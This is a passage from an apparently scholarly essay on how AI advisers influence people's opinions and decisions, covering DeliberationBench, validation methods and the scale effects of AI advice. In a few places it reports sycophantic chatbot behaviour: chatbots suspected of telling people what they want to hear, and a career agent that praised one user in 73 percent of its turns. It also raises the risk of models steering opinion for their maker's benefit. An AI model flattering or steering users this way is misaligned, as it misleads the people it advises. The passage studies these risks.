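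### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Another approach is to compare a tool's influence with a form of influence that people already accept. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as the comparison in *DeliberationBench*. They argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that balanced briefings, questions to competing experts and discussion with a cross-section of the public are a fair way to change someone's mind. If a chatbot changes opinions in roughly the same direction as these polls do, that counts in its favor.

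The researchers asked 4,088 people in the United States for their views on policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models. Four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023 had asked about the same 65 proposals, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. Three quarters of the participants discussed the policies with the chatbot. The rest talked to it about travel, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing the policies from the effect of using a chatbot.

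People who discussed the policies changed their answers by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for questions on US politics and 1.30 points for questions about AI. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the conversations too (p = 0.02 for the political questions and p = 0.01 for those about AI). The conversations about travel showed no such relationship, which is good evidence that the content of the discussions mattered.

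After the polls, opinions were closer together, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points. But after the conversations, opinions were slightly further apart, and the gap between the parties had hardly changed. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chatbots were more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

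The benchmark is only as good as the polls, and these also depend on the choices of the experts who decide what goes into the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy and that old results go out of date. A chatbot might also inform people better than a poll did and score lower as a result. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, because a model could produce the same changes of opinion by quite different means.

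The comparison also uses averages, which can't show whether any one person ended up closer to their own informed view. No assembly has deliberated on whether this applicant should take this job, so the nearest equivalent would be a group of people with similar offers who had talked to former employees and to a careers adviser with no stake in the outcome.

### Agreement, later experience and consent

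If several procedures reach the same answer, the settings of any one of them seem less important. How much less depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose that three procedures each have a 70 percent chance of being right about whether the applicant would accept after full consideration. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

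If all three share the same blind spots and so always agree, it is still 0.70.

Procedures that differ only in their language model are probably closer to the second case. All six of Jang and colleagues' simulated panels ended with majorities against the two nuclear reactors, although the real panel had favored them. Yet when the researchers asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly gave the real panel's recommendation. Hewitt and colleagues likewise found no significant overall difference in how their six models influenced people, even though participants rated the conversations quite differently. Agreement would mean more if it came from dissimilar methods, such as an estimate from the applicant's past choices, a conversation with a reflection agent, and the opinion of a friend who once had a long commute.

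Developers can also compare a tool's answers with those of people who later received the facts. Tom could use his adviser to predict what 200 applicants will think of their offers after a trial week, then ask them. He should judge the adviser only by applicants he didn't use to adjust it, and Cummins shows why. In the study of 85 people, Cummins chose the settings that best matched one half, where the simulated correlation was 0.169 and the real one 0.165. In the other half, the same settings gave −0.02, while the real figure was 0.357. The chosen settings held up much better in the larger study of political attitudes, scoring 0.88 in one half and 0.80 in the other, so Tom also needs a fairly large group.

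This is the strongest check for instrumental correction, because it compares the tool with people who know what the tool was meant to predict. It works less well for intrinsic desires, because the job may have changed what people want.

Consent has more to do with whose settings the tool uses than with accuracy. If the applicant agrees beforehand to a set of facts, their order and a rule for stopping, those settings are partly the applicant's own. The applicant has to agree to the settings themselves, before the tool can influence what they approve of. In the savings program, for example, nearly all the employees wanted to meet the consultant, but there is no sign that they knew about the 5 percent limit on the advice. A developer could show the applicant Ines's and Tom's columns side by side and let them choose one or see both versions.

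Such an agreement is worth little if the system doesn't behave as described, which is another reason to audit real conversations. Nepal and colleagues found that the same career agent, with the same instructions, praised one participant in 24 percent of its turns and another in 73 percent.

Consent doesn't make the answer correct, and people may agree to settings they don't understand. Feeling that a decision is one's own is a separate matter. Nagaraj cites research in which people valued things more when they had put effort into making them, and suggests that people may regret a decision less if they feel they made it themselves. This is a good reason to let the applicant do the work. But the feeling of ownership is a poor test of whether the builder shaped the result, because a persuasive tool that required a lot of effort might also produce it.

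### Human advisers and systems that advise millions

A natural reply is that human advisers do all of this too. A careers adviser decides what to mention first, has opinions about ambition, and ends the meeting after an hour. Ludwig and colleagues cite Thaler and Sunstein's point that no way of presenting a choice is neutral, and Nagaraj adds that coaches and therapists are valuable even though they are biased and fallible. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an adviser with no influence. An AI adviser as fair and well informed as a good human one would greatly help people who can't afford a human adviser.

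Errors by many human advisers can cancel out across a population, while a single AI system's errors can all push in the same direction. Suppose that 1,000 human advisers each advise 1,000 job applicants, and that each adviser's habits change 20 clients' decisions. If half the advisers lean toward accepting and half toward declining, about 10,000 people take jobs they would have refused, and about 10,000 refuse jobs they would have taken. If one AI system advises all million applicants and changes decisions at the same rate, all 20,000 changes go in the same direction. The system treats each client no worse than a human adviser would, but it could leave a region short of train drivers or persuade a generation to stay close to home. Nepal and colleagues make a similar point about their career agent, whose effects on each person were small.

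A second opinion also helps less when the adviser is a chatbot. An applicant who doubts a human adviser can ask another with different habits. Hewitt and colleagues' six models had similar influence, which suggests that someone who switches chatbots may hear much the same thing. The company behind a system can quickly change the advice it gives everyone, and may have an interest in what people decide. Hewitt and colleagues consider it especially worrying when a model's influence departs from the polls in a way that benefits its maker.

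On the other hand, a system with millions of users is much easier to study than a careers adviser. Nobody can find out what an adviser would have told the same client if the meeting had started with the salary. With the system, a developer can randomly split the users who agree to take part, and describe the commute first to one half and the salary first to the other. If 52 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other decline their offers, the order changes about 4 decisions in every 100, and the system can tell the next applicant this before they choose which to hear about first.
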